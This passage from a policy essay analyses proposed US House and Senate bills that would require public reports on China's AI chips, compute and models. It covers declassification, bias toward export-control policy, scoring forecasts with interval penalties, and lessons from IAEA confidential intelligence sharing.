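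The bill also has a drafting problem. The figure for last year covers chips from "leading entities", while the forecast covers all AI chips from China. Suppose the first report forecasts 1,000,000 chips and the second finds that leading entities made 900,000. Readers could not tell whether the forecast was too high or smaller companies made the other 100,000.

One clause would require the secretaries to put each Chinese statistic, where applicable, next to the relevant figures for the United States and partner countries. This would fix a weakness of NIEs, which do not make such comparisons. The results would also depend on what is measured. The American company Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of them in Taiwan, so the United States would look dominant if the table showed who designs chips but weak if it showed where companies make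 them.

### The House version

The Senate sponsors took most of their text from the U.S. House's *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), which James Moylan, Guam's delegate, introduced that November with Vindman and Bill Huizenga. Under the House bill, the Commerce Department would write the report alone and send it to two committees, neither of them an intelligence committee. Under the Senate bill, the report would go to both intelligence committees, whose staff are better placed to compare the public text with the secret evidence.

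The House sponsors would require the same three public items but make no exception for sources and methods. If an agency knew a factory's output from only one informant, officials would have to risk the informant, break the law or round the figure until it was almost useless. The Senate exception avoids this problem, but officials could use it to leave out an awkward figure without telling anyone. A compromise would let them withhold a required figure if they publicly disclosed the omission, so that readers would at least know what was missing.

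The AIP's *China AI Power Report Act of 2025* page lists no action on the House bill after its introduction. In June 2026, Moylan offered the bill's text as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The amendment apparently never reached the floor, as the list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* includes none from Moylan. The House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

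### A report based on public tests

House appropriators took a narrower approach in April 2026. Their draft spending bill would give the State Department 180 days to report on China's progress towards AI that can do research and improve itself without human help, according to The Star's *US lawmakers move to mandate first comprehensive review of China’s AI capabilities* (2026). The department would have to use "independent, publicly available benchmarks" and compare Chinese systems with American ones from the same period. It would also name China's leading AI companies and compare the two countries' approaches to AI safety.

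This proposal covers one of the subjects that the secretaries could keep secret under the Senate bill. Because the evidence would come from public tests, officials could publish the findings with almost no risk to a source. But the tests would not cover any unreleased Chinese model. The House passed the spending bill in July and sent it to the Senate, according to the legislative news site Legis1.

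The Star reports that the same committee had already given NIST $10 million in the 2026 financial year and told it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and estimate the gap between American and Chinese progress. CAISI's published estimates of the gap in months fit that instruction. A new law would therefore add little information about released models, though it could add more about chips, compute and unreleased systems.

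| Subject | Senate annual report | House annual report | State Department report | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made last year and expected next year | Unclassified, unless that would expose secrets | Unclassified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Spread of Chinese AI abroad | Unclassified, with the same exception | Unclassified | Not specified | Required, may be secret |
| Training compute | Required, may be secret | Required, may be secret | Not specified | Not specified |
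| Ability to automate AI research | Required, may be secret | Required, may be secret | Required, using public tests | Not specified |
| Comparison with the United States | Where applicable | Where applicable | Required | Not specified |
| Policy recommendations | To strengthen export controls | To strengthen export controls | Not specified | To counter malign uses |

### Telling Congress about releases

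None of these texts would restrain an official who publishes selected intelligence at some other time. Section 307 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill addresses that case. It would require the Director of National Intelligence to notify both intelligence committees after using the power to declassify or downgrade intelligence, and each agency to do the same after releasing something under the public-interest test. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026 and complained in its report that it had not received timely notice of past declassifications. The committee also wants the notice immediately, in writing and with a copy of the released material.

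Notice to the committee would help less than it seems to. If officials released four alarming reports out of ten, the committee would receive only those four, which the public could already read. Its staff would have to ask for the other six, though unlike the public, they could expect to see them. The section also does not mention releases that the president makes directly.

### Who wants a public report, and why

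Supporters of the annual report mainly want to improve export controls. FDD Action's *H.R. 6275, China AI Power Report Act* (2025), an endorsement from a Washington advocacy group, argues that a yearly assessment would keep the controls "adaptive, targeted, and effective". According to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026), Husted said that his and Warner's bills would help Americans understand what China is doing and would aid enforcement. The Heritage Foundation has proposed a China Tech Power Report, which, as its name suggests, would cover technology more widely. CNAS wants quick public assessments of each new Chinese model.

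A secret report to the right committees might be enough for setting export controls, but a public one would also inform others who make decisions about AI. The Senate Intelligence Committee has 17 members, and the other 83 senators also vote on chips, research budgets and AI safety. State legislators write AI laws too and normally see no secret intelligence. Companies decide how long to test a model before release and whether to build their products on a Chinese one. The Senate committee's plan to brief leading AI developers in confidence would reach some of these companies, but few of the businesses that only use AI.

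Safety is another reason to require public assessments, although the sponsors do not mention it in their bills. American developers that overestimate China's progress might sacrifice safety unnecessarily, as a misinformed leader does in the race model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. An accurate report could correct the overestimate.

The best-known objection is that an accurate report of a close race could make both sides less careful. This objection comes from the same model, and Armstrong and colleagues share it. Jones and Harrington raise other problems, including the danger to sources and the blame that politicians may put on analysts.

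How much the objection matters depends on what readers already believe. CAISI, Epoch AI and newspapers have all reported that China's best public models are only months behind, so repeating this in an annual report would add little pressure. News about chips would probably reassure Americans, since the intelligence agencies expected China to struggle to make advanced chips in volume. Discovering a secret Chinese model that had caught up would be more alarming, but officials could keep that in the annex under either bill. The three public items, even if true and widely read, are therefore unlikely to set off a more reckless race or to correct a false belief about unreleased models.

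### A report written to support a policy

The stronger objection to these bills is that Congress would be ordering evidence for a policy it already favours. Both versions of the annual report would require officials to recommend ways to "strengthen export controls", but not to present the case for loosening any of them. The sponsors also want a description of the methods that Chinese entities use to "steal" AI technology. They list unauthorised distillation as an example, though whether distillation is theft is unsettled. Husted has said that China's strategy "has never been to compete, but to steal and exploit". Pentagon officials also wanted to support a policy they already favoured when they overstated the Soviet lasers in *Soviet Military Power*.

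There would also be pressure to understate China's progress. The Commerce Department runs the export controls, so in the House version it would be assessing the results of its own policy. Officials who want to show that the controls are working have a reason to report that China is behind, while those who want more staff or stricter rules have a reason to report that it is catching up. The department would also have to cover China's progress in replacing controlled technology with its own, which could reveal a drawback of the controls. The Senate sponsors added the State Department, but it has its own interests, so the assessment would still lack an independent author.

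Congress could easily correct the bias. It could ask for the strongest evidence that the controls have failed or backfired, as well as for ways to strengthen them. It could also assign the assessment to the National Intelligence Council and leave the recommendations to the two departments. Analysts would still feel political pressure, but they would not be assessing a policy that their own department carries out.

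### When to publish

A fixed publication date would prevent officials from choosing when to publish, as they could with the Iraq white paper and the CIA's 2025 judgment on COVID-19. If the law also requires the same figures every year, readers have less reason to suspect that someone chose them for effect, because legislators would have decided which figures to require before anyone knew whether they would be alarming.

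Annual reporting suits chips better than models, because chip factories take years to build and last year's output figures are still useful the next spring. Z.ai and Moonshot AI released three notable models between June and August 2026, and the gap between Chinese and American models was less than a year. An annual judgment about the best Chinese model could therefore be out of date by the time it was published. Congress could ask for chip figures once a year and for CAISI's test results soon after each important model release.

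More frequent reports would take more staff time, and officials would already have to cover 16 subjects in each annual report. The Senate Intelligence Committee's intelligence bill would repeal other reporting requirements that the committee considers unnecessary, outdated or duplicative. A report limited to chips, compute, the best models and AI research done by AI would probably be better than one that also covers humanoid robot prices.

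### Dissents and the standard of proof

The U.S. Senate bill would require Commerce and State to consult other agencies but not to publish their objections. One of those agencies is the Department of Energy, which the Iraq white paper did not name as a dissenter. Congress could give any consulted agency the right to publish a short signed dissent next to the judgment it disputes. An agency that needs to protect a source could sign a statement that it disagrees and explain why in the annex.

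The secretaries also would not have to state how likely or how well supported their judgments are. Section 603 of the Senate's intelligence bill would write the intelligence agencies' analytic standards into law, but only for intelligence products, so it probably would not cover a report by Commerce and State. Congress could apply the same standards to the China report.

The secretaries may also draw on companies, universities and "relevant media outlets", which is sensible because outsiders know a lot about Chinese AI. However, a newspaper may only be repeating an American official or an AI company, so the authors should give the original source of each important claim, or at least its type.

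Cleared reviewers at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could read the annex and publish a one-page opinion on whether the public part fairly represents it. They would probably have caught an editor's removal of the Air Force's dissent from a paper on drones.

### Scoring the forecasts

The bills already require the beginnings of a system for scoring forecasts. Officials would forecast the next year's chip output and, a year later, report what factories made. If Congress required both figures to cover the same companies, anyone could compare them. The reported output would still be an estimate, so officials should be free to correct it later and should disclose any correction.

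A single forecast such as "800,000 chips" tells readers nothing about the authors' confidence. It would be better to publish a range that they think has an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Statisticians have a penalty for such ranges that discourages both vagueness and false precision. The forecaster pays the width of the range, plus ten times any distance by which the answer falls outside it. (The factor is 2 divided by the 20 percent chance of a miss.)

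| Forecast range | Actual output | Penalty, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 to 900,000 | 700,000 | 300 |
| 600,000 to 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 300 + 10 × 100 = 1,300 |
| 740,000 to 760,000 | 700,000 | 20 + 10 × 40 = 420 |
| 100,000 to 2,000,000 | 700,000 | 1,900 |

The cautious forecaster in the last row gives a range that contains the answer but still scores worst. An agency that hedged to avoid embarrassment would therefore have a worse published record.

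However, one forecast a year is too few to show whether the analysts are reliable. The law would produce four reports, and nobody would have to report the outcome of the last forecast, so only three would be scored. Analysts whose 80 percent ranges contain the answer 80 percent of the time would be right on all three about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). Overconfident analysts, whose 80 percent ranges contain the answer only half the time, would be right on all three one time in eight. A perfect record would therefore be some evidence that the analysts are well calibrated, but not enough to trust them on anything important.

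With ten forecasts per report, there would be 30 to score. The honest analysts would have a 97 percent chance of getting at least 20 right, and the overconfident ones a 5 percent chance. These figures assume that the forecasts are independent, but several forecasts about one factory would not be. Officials could vary the subjects by including test scores, release dates and the number of Chinese models above some public threshold.

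### Telling an international body instead

Some information could support an agreement between rivals without reaching the public. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, studies this possibility for nuclear weapons. A government that discovers another state's secret nuclear site may want the world to act but fear that publication will expose its source. It can instead tell an international organisation that has inspectors and can keep the information secret. Carnegie and Carson found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) improved its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Other changes in the same years, including the end of the Cold War and changes to the IAEA's powers, may explain part of these results.

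Two cases show what such a body can and cannot do. In a closed session in February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The board demanded an inspection, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Ten years later, American officials gave the IAEA documents about a supposed Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger. Its experts soon concluded that they were forged. An outside body that sees the evidence can therefore catch a mistake that readers of a public summary would miss.

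Carnegie and Carson also warn that governments with good intelligence gain influence over an organisation that depends on them. These governments can choose which reports to share privately, just as they can choose which to publish. A body that received only four of ten reports would be no better informed than the public would be if those four were published, unless it could draw on inspectors or other members' intelligence.

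AI lacks most of the conditions that made the nuclear arrangement work. States that join the nuclear treaty accept limits and inspections, but no comparable treaty limits how they train AI models, so an international body would have no violation to investigate. China would distrust a body made up of American allies, and American agencies would hesitate to share secrets about China with one that employed Chinese officials. A joint Anglo-American test of a downloaded model, such as the test of Kimi K3, avoids the problem of sharing secrets only because it uses none.

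House appropriators have proposed funding research on "verification approaches for potential international agreements" in the same draft as the State Department report, according to The Star. The Senate Intelligence Committee would require an intelligence assessment at least 90 days before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. Either measure could help negotiators decide what each side would need to know about the other, and how quickly.

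A confidential body would be most useful if both countries had promised to limit something, such as the size of training runs. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, rivals may hold back only if they can see each other doing so, and the body could tell each country whether the other was holding back. It would do little for state legislators or companies unless it also published its conclusions, as the IAEA often does while keeping members' intelligence secret. Legislators and companies would then have the opinion of someone outside both governments who had seen some of the evidence.
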